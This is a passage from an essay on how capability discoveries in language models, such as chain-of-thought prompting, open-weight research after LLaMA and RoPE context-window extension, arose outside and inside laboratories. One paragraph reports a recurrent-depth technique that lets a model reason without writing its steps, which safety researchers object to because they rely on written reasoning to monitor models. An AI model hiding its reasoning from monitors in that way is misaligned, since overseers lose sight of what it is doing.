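The laboratories then went back to training models to work step by step. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked solutions to school maths problems and released the problems as a benchmark, GSM8K. The fine-tuned model solved 33% of the test problems, or 55% when a second model judged candidate solutions. The same year, in *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate calculations on what they called a scratchpad. Gwern counts the scratchpad as a rediscovery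 of the players' trick. He says that EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open models, had rediscovered it before any academics did, but he gives no date or details.

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google published the version that made the idea famous, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wrote eight maths problems with worked solutions, which they called chains of thought, and placed them before each test question. For comparison, they used the same eight problems with only the final answers. PaLM, Google's largest model, solved 18% of GSM8K with answers alone and 57% with worked solutions. The second score was slightly higher than that of the best previous system, which had needed fine-tuning and a second model.

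A few months later, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google showed that the examples were not essential. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, started the model's answer with the words "Let's think step by step", let it write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. This was much closer to what the players had done. Kojima and colleagues also reran the Google team's method on a version of GPT-3 that they used through OpenAI's API:

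| What GPT-3 received with each question | Solved, MultiArith | Solved, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with worked solutions | 93.0% | 48.7% |

MultiArith is an older set of multi-step word problems. A prompt with one added sentence and no examples did far better on both benchmarks than a prompt with eight examples that showed no reasoning.

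### What the papers added

The forum posts showed that GPT-3 could sometimes solve a problem this way, but not how often it did so or whether the steps were the reason.

An early reader had proposed a good test of the second point. Replying to the user whose GPT-3 wrote its reasoning in parentheses, the reader suggested putting the reasoning after the answer to see whether accuracy changed. If it didn't, the reasoning might be only a made-up justification. Wei and colleagues ran this test a year and a half later. The models did about as well with the reasoning after the answer as with no reasoning at all, so the order mattered.

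They tried two other variations. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no steps in words. In the other, it wrote only an equation. The dots didn't help. The equation helped little on GSM8K, but it helped more on problems of one or two steps, where it is easy to derive from the question. The benefit of worked solutions didn't depend on one person's writing style. Two other members of the team wrote their own, and all the versions clearly beat the standard prompt.

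The most important addition was the comparison across sizes. Wei and colleagues tested five families of models, ranging from 350 million to 540 billion weights, and found gains only in models with roughly 100 billion or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. The gains were also largest on hard problems. The biggest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, while scores on the easiest one-step problems barely moved or fell.

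The team also read the reasoning behind 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from one of Google's models. The reasoning was sound for 48 of the correct answers, and the other two were right by chance. For 23 of the wrong answers, the reasoning was almost right, with a slip in calculation or a missing step.

A forum reader couldn't have learned any of this from a transcript, but much of it didn't require a laboratory. OpenAI's API offered GPT-3 in several sizes, and suitable maths problem sets had been available for years. In 2020, someone with an API account and a few hundred problems could have shown that worked solutions worked better in prompts than bare answers, and that small versions of GPT-3 gained nothing. Takeshi Kojima, who led the later paper, ran his main experiments from a university through the same API. Only the tests on Google's private models needed access that outsiders couldn't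 buy.

### Did the gain hold?

The effect held up very well on maths. In Kojima and colleagues' rerun, GPT-3 scored more than three times as high on GSM8K as it did with examples that gave only answers. Their own one-sentence prompt also raised PaLM's score from 12.5% to 43%, so the effect was not limited to one company's model.

The results for common-sense questions were weaker. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several facts, the one-sentence prompt seemed to raise GPT-3's score from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far below what guessing would give. When Kojima and colleagues changed the phrase that asked for the final answer, the ordinary prompt scored 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt 52.3%, so the whole improvement had come from the baseline's poor wording. The same change hardly affected the GSM8K result.

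In 2024, Sprague and colleagues described the limits of chain of thought more generally, in a paper whose title includes the finding that it "helps mainly on math and symbolic reasoning". Gwern's directory of research on the subject, *'inner monologue (AI)'*, lists the paper. Even with that limit, the technique brings a large gain in an important area.

### How much sooner did the field have it?

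The players were about 18 months ahead of Wei and colleagues, but accounts that start from the published papers miss this. For instance, the researcher and designer Andy Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the Google paper. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, he treats the gap as a case of people learning late that a publicly released model was much more capable than they had thought, and he doubts that anyone can reliably measure what a model can do before its release. His point about testing holds, but some people had learned within weeks that the model was more capable than they had thought.

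Whether those 18 months count as lead time depends on who needed the technique. Enthusiasts had it in the summer of 2020, and anyone building a product on GPT-3 could have used it, but the research literature shows no benefit until much later.

It is hard to show that the laboratories learned anything from the forums. According to the summary of Reisner's article on his website, the industry is "just copying a trick" from 4chan. The two main papers don't support such a direct link. Wei and colleagues introduce their method as a combination of two lines of published research, one on training models to write out reasoning and one on prompting with examples. They don't mention the game there.

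Early users may have influenced the later research indirectly in two ways. The first is through a 2021 paper on hand-written prompts by Reynolds and McDonell, which both Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues cite. Reynolds and McDonell proposed opening GPT-3's answer with a sentence about splitting the problem into steps, but gave no measurements of how well that worked. Wei and colleagues cite the paper for a different point, that results vary with the choice of examples. The second is through training data, which would have left no citation. Kojima and colleagues say that OpenAI fine-tuned the GPT-3 version in their main experiments on data collected through its API. That data may have included early users' step-by-step prompts, but outsiders can't check.

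Laboratory researchers may also have read the posts. Gwern says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and it would be surprising if none of them worked at OpenAI or Google. But researchers who knew about the trick may still not have thought it worth a paper. In 2020 the evidence for it consisted of anonymous transcripts of a fantasy game, with an unknown number of failures left out, so a sceptical researcher had good reason to ignore it.

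The number of players probably mattered less than their variety. Several people found versions of the trick within weeks of getting access, which suggests that a much smaller crowd would have found it too. Playing a game helped because players were used to giving instructions to characters, whereas OpenAI's researchers had tested arithmetic by asking for the answer. More players would not have produced the missing controlled comparison, because hardly anyone on the forums had a reason to spend a week scoring several hundred maths problems.

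The case is also no evidence for releasing weights. Access to a large closed model was more useful here than full control of a small open one. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, and its API didn't yet offer fine-tuning, so the players could only type prompts. The largest GPT-2 model, which anyone could download, had 1.5 billion weights, far below the size at which Wei and colleagues saw any gain. A tinkerer who tried the trick on it would probably have concluded that it didn't work.

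### From prompts to training

Within months of the papers establishing the effect, researchers found that a model did better still if it wrote many chains of thought for the same question and gave the most common answer. This raised PaLM's GSM8K score to 74%.

Developers then began training models to reason step by step instead of relying on the prompt. By 2023, Gwern writes, it was standard to train models on reasoning written by other models, which brought large gains in capability. Models trained specifically to reason at length before answering, largely through reinforcement learning, were still new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Users of these models no longer need to ask for steps. In May 2026, one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

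OpenAI has since begun to move some of the reasoning out of the text. Its Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report. The model can run part of its network repeatedly before it writes the next word, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Safety researchers object because they rely on the written steps to see what a model is doing. Recurrent depth is a change to the architecture, so nobody can add it with a prompt, whereas players could find the original trick by typing into a game.

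## The release of LLaMA's weights in 2023

AI Dungeon's players could change only the text that went into GPT-3, but in early 2023 outsiders got the weights of a comparable model when Meta released LLaMA. Meta said on 24 February that it wanted to let researchers without much computing infrastructure study such models (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). The largest version had 65 billion weights, but a smaller one was more useful to people with a single machine. On his blog the same day, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Meta's paper, which reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on one graphics processor (Willison, 2023).

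Meta offered the download only to researchers it approved, and only for non-commercial use. Within days, someone posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could get it. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that by 8 March the leak had started a public argument about whether AI research should be open. In a June letter about the release, members of the U.S. Senate (2023) called the leak regrettable but predictable. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, in July under a licence that allowed commercial use.

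Before LLaMA, researchers already had GPT-2 and several other language models with open weights, though these were weaker for their size. LLaMA's release may therefore have led to new research, or it may only have given people a better model for work they would have done anyway.

### Did researchers become more active?

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) studied this question using data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Habibi collected weekly counts of contributions, which include changing code, reviewing other people's changes and handling bug reports, for about 6,400 people who had worked on the code behind papers on language models. Habibi compared them with about 4,800 people who had contributed to 20 popular projects unrelated to AI, rather than with other AI researchers, because LLaMA could have affected those researchers too.

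The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose language-model researchers became 50% more active after the release and the other programmers 10% more active. The method attributes the extra 40 percentage points to the release, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

In Habibi's main estimate, the researchers' contributions rose by 120% relative to the comparison group's. The rise was 135% for academics and 89% for people in industry. The overall figure ranged from 40% to 140%, depending on the method and period.

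These percentages average each person's change relative to their own earlier level, so people who rarely used GitHub strongly influence them. Someone who went from one contribution every four weeks to one a week counts as a rise of 300%. In plain counts, the average researcher made 0.78 more contributions a week. Another regression on the plain counts gave 1.133, and Habibi doesn't say whether this is a ratio. If it is, as its small margin of error suggests, total activity rose by only about 13%.

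Changes to code in public projects rose less than half as much as contributions overall. The rise was statistically significant for academics but not for people in industry. But the industry estimate is so imprecise that the two groups may not have differed.

Other things could explain the rise. Language-model research was already booming, and the researchers' activity had been growing faster than the comparison group's before the release. Habibi therefore reran the analysis with a separate linear trend for each group, and the estimate rose slightly to 134%. Weighting the comparison group to match the researchers' earlier pattern gave a similar result.

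OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, less than three weeks after LLaMA. To exclude its influence, Habibi used daily data that ended the day before GPT-4's release. The rise was smaller but still significant, and no jump was visible after GPT-4 came out. This check can't exclude the influence of the API that OpenAI released on 1 March, which gave developers access to the model behind ChatGPT.

Conference deadlines are another possible cause. Two big deadlines fell in late January, before the release, and the NeurIPS deadline fell on 17 May. Habibi points out that activity was just as high the week after the NeurIPS deadline as the week of it. But researchers work towards a deadline for months, and the comparison group, programmers on non-AI projects, doesn't share their calendar, so it can't remove this effect.

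The choice of researchers may be a more serious problem. Habibi took them from a list of papers that ran until January 2024, and does not mention excluding papers published after the release. If those papers were included, someone who wrote code for a paper published in the summer of 2023 counts as a language-model researcher, and would probably have been busier in April than in January even if Meta had released nothing. Habibi tried two other ways of identifying language-model papers, with similar results, but neither solves this problem.

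Habibi also had no data on who used LLaMA, and says that the limitations rule out strong causal claims. The timing of changes in the researchers' contributions hints that people did use it. Contributions fell sharply in the week of the release, then climbed for five or six weeks and levelled off. Habibi attributes the drop to people putting their existing projects aside to try the new model. That is plausible, but so is an unrelated cause.

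Even a perfect version of this study would measure GitHub activity rather than discoveries, and a corrected typo can count for as much as a new algorithm. In the growth equation, Habibi's result is a rise in R, the amount of research, and the number of new ideas rises by less than R does if λ is below 1. The data also mostly exclude hobbyists who got LLaMA through the leak, unless they had worked on the code for a paper.

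### What researchers do with weights

Published papers give a better idea of what people use weights for. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, studied them for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open-weight models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 but not the original LLaMA. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. Of about 550 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. Many did so in more than one way:

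| Use of the weights | Share of papers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Training models on chemistry problems |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Working out how its layers build up a prediction |
| Compression | 27% | Shrinking a model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion |
| Other modifications | 16% | Letting a model handle longer texts |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Training Llama 2 on a large collection of medical articles |
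| Combining models | 8% | Merging a general model with one specialised in biology |
| Testing on hardware | 1% | Running Llama 3 on a phone |

Miller and colleagues then reviewed papers on two closed families, GPT-4 and Claude 3. All 129 papers that used these models did so by prompting them. A separate search found eight papers whose authors had fine-tuned one of OpenAI's models through its API. Users of that service could train on at most 512 megabytes of data and change only a few settings, and they couldn't look inside the model.

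The study shows that people with access to a model's weights can and do run more kinds of experiment. It is weaker evidence that their ideas are more varied. Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, and closed models allow little except prompting, so much of the contrast follows from how they built the two samples. They also classified papers by what researchers did to the model, not by what the researchers were trying to find out, so all the research on step-by-step prompting, which produced one of the largest gains of the period, would fall into one category. The fine-tuning category covers everything from a new training method to a familiar method applied to a new subject. Of its 174 papers, 149 introduced new data.

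Some of the work produced techniques that others adopted. In 2021, researchers at Stanford published prefix-tuning, which adapts a model to a task without changing most of its weights. Other papers have cited it more than 4,000 times. In 2022, university researchers published FlashAttention, a way to process long texts with less memory and computation. At least seven other papers in the CSET sample used it.

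Both groups demonstrated their technique on GPT-2, which was far behind the best models by then. Access to weights helped them, but they didn't need a strong model. Researchers could probably have tested FlashAttention without any released weights, just as they can test a new architecture without them.

Universities took part in 87% of the papers that needed weights and companies in half; many involved both. This fits the idea that open weights help people who can't afford to pretrain a model, although academics also publish more than companies do. Miller and colleagues don't estimate what these researchers would have done without the weights. Economists could estimate something similar in biology because access changed for some research materials but not for others.

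### Easier access to engineered mice

Biologists study diseases in mice with altered genes. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making such mice, called Cre-lox and Onco. Its licence required academics to report their progress every year, limited their freedom to share mice, and gave the company a share of any commercial product. Few institutions signed. A laboratory that made its own mouse would need at least 18 months and might still infringe a patent.

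In 1998 and 1999, DuPont agreed with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to let academics use Cre-lox and Onco mice under a simple, free licence. Researchers could then order them from a non-profit supplier. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) used the change as a natural experiment. It compared 130 Cre-lox and Onco mice with 2,041 others, mostly knock-out mice. The University of Utah had a patent on the knock-out method but didn't enforce it, so access to those mice stayed the same.

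Biologists who use one of these mice normally cite the article that first described it. Murray and colleagues collected about 432,000 such citations. After the agreements, and once there had been time for new research to appear, annual citations of the Cre-lox and Onco articles were 30% higher than expected from the comparison. The effect grew from 22% in the first three years to 43% later.

To find out whether this was only more of the same research, they checked whether the authors, institutions, keywords and journals of the citing articles had already appeared in earlier citations of the same mouse:

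| Feature of the citing article | Change in citations where it was new to that mouse | Change where it was not new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior author | +38% | +13%, not significant |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Keyword | +26% | −8%, not significant |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

The keywords are the best evidence of variety. New keywords increased, while the old ones did not become more common, as they would have if biologists had simply done more of the same work. The increase in new keywords would not be enough evidence by itself, because a larger number of articles will usually contain more of them even if the research is no more varied. The newcomers seem to have brought their own research problems, as von Hippel's account of users would predict.

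A keyword that is new for one mouse may be familiar elsewhere in biology. Some of the newcomers may have repeated on a Cre-lox mouse what others had already done on a knock-out mouse. Others may have switched to Cre-lox mice from another animal, in which case the citations overstate the growth in total research. The separate results for Cre-lox mice are also less certain because the sample included only 28 of them.

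Opening up a tool can also weaken the incentive to make new ones. The journal version of the study, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. It also confirmed that the agreements had brought in new researchers and more varied research.

### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Around 2000, two groups were racing to sequence the human genome, or read all of its DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project released its data for anyone to use. Celera, a private company, published a draft in 2001 but restricted its use. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research. Companies paid millions of dollars a year for access, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced that gene again, and by 2003 it had done so for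 all of them.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had held to other genes. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of Celera's genes, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals were using 3% of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes may have been less promising because the public project had first targeted genes it knew to be medically important. One way Williams addressed this was to follow the same genes over time. While Celera's restrictions applied, a gene received about 0.11 fewer papers a year than it otherwise would have, a large drop compared with the average of roughly 0.25.

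Williams also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year. Research on the second group therefore started a year later. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year, but scientists still knew less about the second group years afterwards. The data were consistent with an extra year of restrictions leaving knowledge permanently a year behind. Across all her tests, she estimated that Celera's restrictions had reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

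The world would not necessarily have been better off without Celera. The public project sped up its plans after Celera entered the race, so the company may have brought forward research on the whole genome while holding back research on its own genes.

### What carries over to language models

Easier access had a sizeable effect in both biology studies, which makes it more believable that LLaMA's release increased research. The studies also suggest that Habibi's main estimate is too high. Opening access to mice that many biologists could hardly get before raised citations by 30%, whereas researchers who wanted to work on language models in early 2023 already had weaker open models and several APIs. It would be surprising if LLaMA had more than doubled their output, and a rise nearer 13% seems more believable.

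It is harder to say for models than for mice whether the additional work was also more varied. Habibi didn't measure variety, and Miller and colleagues had no comparison with a world without open weights. The mouse study suggests looking for newcomers and unfamiliar subjects, and there are signs of both in work on language models, such as the papers on chemistry, skin diseases and chest X-rays that Miller and colleagues describe. But a model that is better at chemistry is often useful only to chemists. For capability discovery, the variety that matters is in techniques that also work on other people's problems.

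The two kinds of mouse may also help show how leaks and licences affect research. Biologists could get Onco mice before the agreement because the supplier had defied DuPont by distributing them since the early 1990s, but using them carried a legal risk, especially for applied work. Cre-lox mice had been much harder to get. After the agreements, citations in basic-research journals more than doubled for Cre-lox mice but did not clearly change for Onco mice. Citations in applied journals rose by 57% for Onco mice and stayed level for Cre-lox mice.

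If language models work the same way, the leak of LLaMA would have been enough for most exploratory work, and Llama 2's commercial licence would mainly have helped people building products. Most capability discovery is exploratory, so the leak in March may have mattered more to it than the release of Llama 2 in July. However, this is a guess based on a small sample of mice, and Llama 2 was also a better model.

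Williams's result is the closest of these to a measurement of lead time, because it suggests that a year's delay in access can delay knowledge by a year. That figure does not apply directly to language models. Celera sold its data to companies and let academics use it, but it could not have studied every gene itself. A laboratory with a closed model has the weights, plenty of compute and a strong reason to look for techniques that improve it. A year without weights might well delay outsiders' discovery of fine-tuning methods by a year, but the laboratory could have found the same methods in the meantime without publishing them.

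## Longer context windows, found on Reddit and at Meta

People who ran LLaMA on their own machines soon hit its length limit. It could take in at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 1,500 English words, so a long conversation or a research paper didn't fit. In June 2023, a hobbyist who posted as kaiokendev and a group of researchers at Meta announced the same solution within days of each other. Other outsiders then improved on it in public.

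### How LLaMA keeps track of positions

In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta (2023) measured perplexity beyond the limit. Perplexity is a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On a collection of books, the smallest LLaMA model had a perplexity of 7.2 with 2,048 tokens of text and over 1,000 with 4,096. More than 10,000 steps of further training on longer texts extended the usable window to only 2,560 tokens.

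The cause was the way LLaMA represents word order. The model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It scores each earlier token by how well its key matches the current token's query, and a higher score gives that earlier token more influence on the prediction. LLaMA builds positions into these scores with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021.

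RoPE divides each list into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and turns the point around the origin. The further along in the text a token is, the further its points turn. In LLaMA, a list has 128 numbers and so 64 pairs. For a token at position m, pair number j turns by the angle

m × θ_j, where θ_j = 10,000^(−2j/128)

and j runs from 0 to 63. The first pair completes a turn about every six tokens, while the last needs about 54,000 tokens. The fast pairs tell neighbouring words apart, and the slow ones keep track of long distances, much like the hands of a clock.

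Because both the query and the key have turned, the score for tokens at positions m and n depends only on the distance between them:

score = sum over all j of [A_j × cos((m − n)θ_j) + B_j × sin((m − n)θ_j)]

Here A_j and B_j depend on the content of the two tokens. Tokens 10 and 15 therefore relate to each other in the same way as tokens 1,010 and 1,015.

This scheme can fail on texts longer than those used in training. In 2,048 tokens, 23 of the 64 pairs don't complete a full turn, so a longer text produces angles that never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues illustrated the problem by fitting curves of this form to random points at distances up to 2,048. The curves stayed between about −1 and 1 within that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it, and a single score that large would outweigh all the others.

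### Position interpolation

Both kaiokendev and the Meta group solved the problem by squeezing the positions of a long text into the range the model already knew. If L is the old limit and L′ the new one, position interpolation replaces each position m with

m × L/L′

Multiplying every position by 1/4 stretches LLaMA's context window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192. Position 8,192 becomes 2,048, and neighbouring tokens are a quarter of a step apart. The model wasn't trained on quarter steps, but they lie between positions it was trained on, where attention scores vary smoothly. Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how far the scores can deviate between those positions, which is about 600 times smaller than the limit for positions outside the trained range.

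Interpolation alone cut the smallest LLaMA model's perplexity on 8,192 tokens from over 1,000 to below 20. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, it was 6.95, better than the original model's perplexity on short texts. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 7.69 after ten times as many steps. The Meta group repeated this with models of up to 65 billion weights and windows of up to 32,768 tokens, using 32 to 128 of Nvidia's A100 processors.

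kaiokendev worked on a smaller scale, with the 13-billion-weight LLaMA and LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. The write-up describes a long series of failures. Shifting the positions during training didn't work, and neither did assigning them at random. Scaling the attention scores according to the length of the text helped, but a story that the model was continuing still ended in a string of words like "Journal" and "Publications".

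The key idea came from a talk by Ofir Press, who had designed a rival to RoPE. Press suspected that models memorise individual positions instead of learning about distance. kaiokendev tested this by restarting the count after every 2,048 tokens, and the model stayed coherent well past 3,000 tokens. Giving each group of four consecutive tokens the same position worked even better, which led kaiokendev to multiply all positions by 1/4. kaiokendev chose 1/4 because OpenAI kept increasing its context windows by a factor of four.

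The two discoveries seem to have been independent. Chen and colleagues wrote that they had heard of kaiokendev's post just before releasing their paper. On 27 June, kaiokendev added a note to the write-up, expressing surprise at the coincidence and recommending the paper, noting its "extensive experimentation". *Nomic Embed* (2024), a report on a later open model, also credits both with proposing the method independently.

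Both started from the same public knowledge, which is how Dasgupta and Maskin explain multiple discovery. RoPE's formula was published, LLaMA's context limit frustrated its users, and several papers had examined why models fail on texts longer than those in their training data.

LMSYS, a research group that builds and tests open chatbots, may have made the discovery independently too, which would make it the third to do so. On 29 June, two days after Meta's paper, it described LongChat, a pair of models fine-tuned from LLaMA by "condensing rotary embeddings", which is the same scaling under another name. LMSYS had probably begun before Meta's paper came out, because two days is very little time to train and test a model, but it could have got the idea from kaiokendev.

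### Improvements on Reddit and GitHub

Interpolation slows the rotation of every pair by the same factor. Stretching the context window fourfold makes the first pair turn a quarter of a radian per token instead of one radian, so neighbouring words are harder to tell apart.

Within days of Meta's paper, a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed a remedy in a post on the LocalLLaMA forum, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. Earlier work with this theory had shown that a network has trouble learning fine detail if its input contains only slowly changing signals. bloc97 concluded that the fast pairs should keep their speed while the slow ones slow down.

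This takes one change to the formula. Instead of shrinking the positions, NTK-aware scaling replaces the base b, which is 10,000 in LLaMA, with

b′ = b × s^(D/(D − 2))

where s is the stretch L′/L and D is the length of the lists, 128. For s = 4, the new base is about 40,900. The first pair then turns exactly as fast as before, the last turns four times more slowly, and a pair in the middle turns about half as fast.

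bloc97 reported that the smallest LLaMA model could handle 4,096 tokens this way with no fine-tuning at all and little loss of quality. The post says that bloc97 worked out the formula "during lunch" and lacked the resources to fine-tune a model. It thanks the people behind SuperHOT, the model for which kaiokendev had developed interpolation.

A fixed stretch hurts performance even when the text is short. Another Reddit user, emozilla, therefore suggested recalculating s as the text grows, a method known as Dynamic NTK. Up to 2,048 tokens, s is 1 and the model behaves exactly like the original. At 3,072 tokens s is 1.5, and at 4,096 it is 2.

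NTK-aware scaling also had a flaw that mattered most for fine-tuning. Some of the pairs between the fastest and the slowest slow down too little, so they still reach unfamiliar angles towards the end of a long text. bloc97 posted a correction on GitHub, which EleutherAI explains on its blog. Known as NTK-by-parts, it sorts the pairs by how many turns they complete within the original window:

- Pairs that complete more than 32 turns keep their speed. In LLaMA these are the fastest 17.
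- Pairs that complete less than one turn slow down by the full factor s, as in plain interpolation. These are the slowest 23.
- The 24 pairs in between get a mixture of the two treatments.

YaRN ("Yet another RoPE extensioN method"), by Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle, Honglu Fan and Enrico Shippole, also sharpens the attention scores. It divides them by a number t, the temperature, so that the best-matching tokens get a larger share of the attention. The four found by experiment that √(1/t) = 0.1 × ln(s) + 1 worked well. For a stretch of s = 8, this multiplies the scores by about 1.46. The idea resembles the scaling by text length that kaiokendev had tried before finding interpolation.

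YaRN's developers compared the four methods on the smallest LLaMA model, with its context window extended 16-fold to 32,768 tokens. The last column of the table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The other columns give perplexities on long mathematical texts, where lower is better. The original model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens and an MMLU score of 35.7%.

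| Method | 2,048 tokens, after 400 steps of fine-tuning | 16,384 tokens, after fine-tuning | 32,768 tokens, after fine-tuning | 32,768 tokens, no fine-tuning | MMLU, after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position interpolation | 5.70 | 3.97 | 3.57 | over 100 | 25.9% |
| NTK-aware | 4.39 | 3.21 | 8.49 | over 10 | 27.7% |
| NTK-by-parts | 4.14 | 3.12 | 2.81 | over 10 | 32.7% |
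| YaRN | 4.19 | 3.09 | 2.77 | 3.45 | 30.0% |

People on GitHub repeated that NTK-aware scaling could not be fine-tuned, but in this test it beat interpolation at 16,384 tokens and failed only at the full length, a problem that NTK-by-parts fixed. YaRN added a temperature to NTK-by-parts, which made an enormous difference without fine-tuning but very little with it, and YaRN scored lower on MMLU than NTK-by-parts. Someone who planned to fine-tune could therefore have left the temperature out.

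The YaRN paper reported that the method needed ten times fewer tokens and 2.5 times fewer training steps than earlier methods, based on 400 steps instead of the 1,000 in Meta's interpolation recipe. When the team extended Llama 2 to 8,192 tokens with each method, the perplexities were practically equal, at 3.35 for YaRN and 3.34 for interpolation. They also extended Llama 2 to 128,000 tokens in 384 GPU-hours on A100s, which a small company or a well-funded hobbyist could afford.

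The main events took about three months:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| By 25 June | kaiokendev publishes the write-up on interpolation |
| By 27 June | Meta's paper on interpolation appears |
| 29 June | LMSYS describes LongChat |
| Within days of Meta's paper | bloc97 posts NTK-aware scaling, and emozilla follows with Dynamic NTK |
| 15 July | llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, adds settings for both interpolation and the base |
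| By 18 July | bloc97 posts NTK-by-parts |
| August | Meta releases Code Llama, which uses a larger base |
| 31 August | The YaRN paper appears |
| September | A second Meta group publishes a study of larger bases |

### Results on harder tests

Perplexity is an incomplete test of long contexts, because a model can often predict the next word from the last few sentences. LMSYS's *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023) reported June tests in which many open models fell short of the length their makers promised, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo did well. YaRN's developers also had doubts about perplexity. Two versions of their model had similar perplexities but differed in how reliably they could find a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text.

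Meta's second group made the most careful comparison. In *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained copies of the smallest Llama 2 model on another 80 billion tokens, in sequences of 32,768, changing only how the model handled positions. One copy used interpolation and another used a base of 500,000. Their perplexity on books hardly differed, at 6.341 and 6.323. But only the copy with the larger base maintained its performance over the full length at repeating the first sentence of the input. It also did slightly better on short tasks.

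This supports bloc97's main idea, that changing the base is better than shrinking the positions. YaRN did less well in the same study. On QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, YaRN's 7-billion-weight model for 128,000 tokens scored 32.3%. Xiong and colleagues' own model of that size scored 43.2%, and one from the company Together, which used plain interpolation, scored 41.2%. YaRN's low perplexity had not predicted this gap. The comparison is unfair to YaRN as a method, though, because Meta had trained its model on 400 billion additional tokens and Together had used example questions and answers, whereas YaRN's developers had run only 600 training steps.

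In retests, raising the base has held up better than the exact formula for how far to raise it. In theory, a base of about 40,900 should extend LLaMA's window to 8,192 tokens, but in *Implement customizable RoPE*, the proposal that added the new settings to llama.cpp, jxy found that a base of 40,000 extended 13-billion-weight models only to about 5,300. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) also found the formula's estimates too low, at a much larger scale. For a window of 64,000 tokens, emozilla's version of the formula gave a base of 4 million, but 8 million worked better. For 512,000 tokens it gave 64 million, but the best results came from bases at least twice as large. Leaving the base at its original value was much worse, so even a poor estimate was useful.

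The explanation may also be incomplete. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) reports that fine-tuning with a smaller base can also help a model handle texts longer than those it trained on, which doesn't follow from bloc97's argument. But *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each context length and finds that this minimum applies in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

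### What the outsiders brought forward

For interpolation, the lead time was days at most. The Meta group had tested models of up to 65 billion weights on as many as 128 processors, so its work must have begun well before kaiokendev's write-up appeared. The public would have had the method by 27 June even if only kaiokendev or only Meta's researchers had tried it, but without Meta's work the field would have had less evidence that it worked.

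Long context windows were not a new capability either. OpenAI was already selling a model with a window of 16,000 tokens, and Anthropic one with 100,000. According to Xiong and colleagues, there was no open recipe that could match them. The discoveries of that summer made long context windows easier to add to open models, but the leading closed laboratories may have learned nothing from them.

The larger base is a second case of multiple discovery. bloc97 posted the idea about two months before *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reported raising the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000. Their programming models, trained on sequences of 16,384 tokens, were stable up to 100,000. When they explain the change, they compare it to Chen and colleagues' interpolation and don't mention Reddit. Xiong and colleagues describe the Reddit suggestion and *Code Llama*'s as concurrent with their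 own. The two Meta papers aren't independent of each other, since Wenhan Xiong and Jingyu Liu worked on both.

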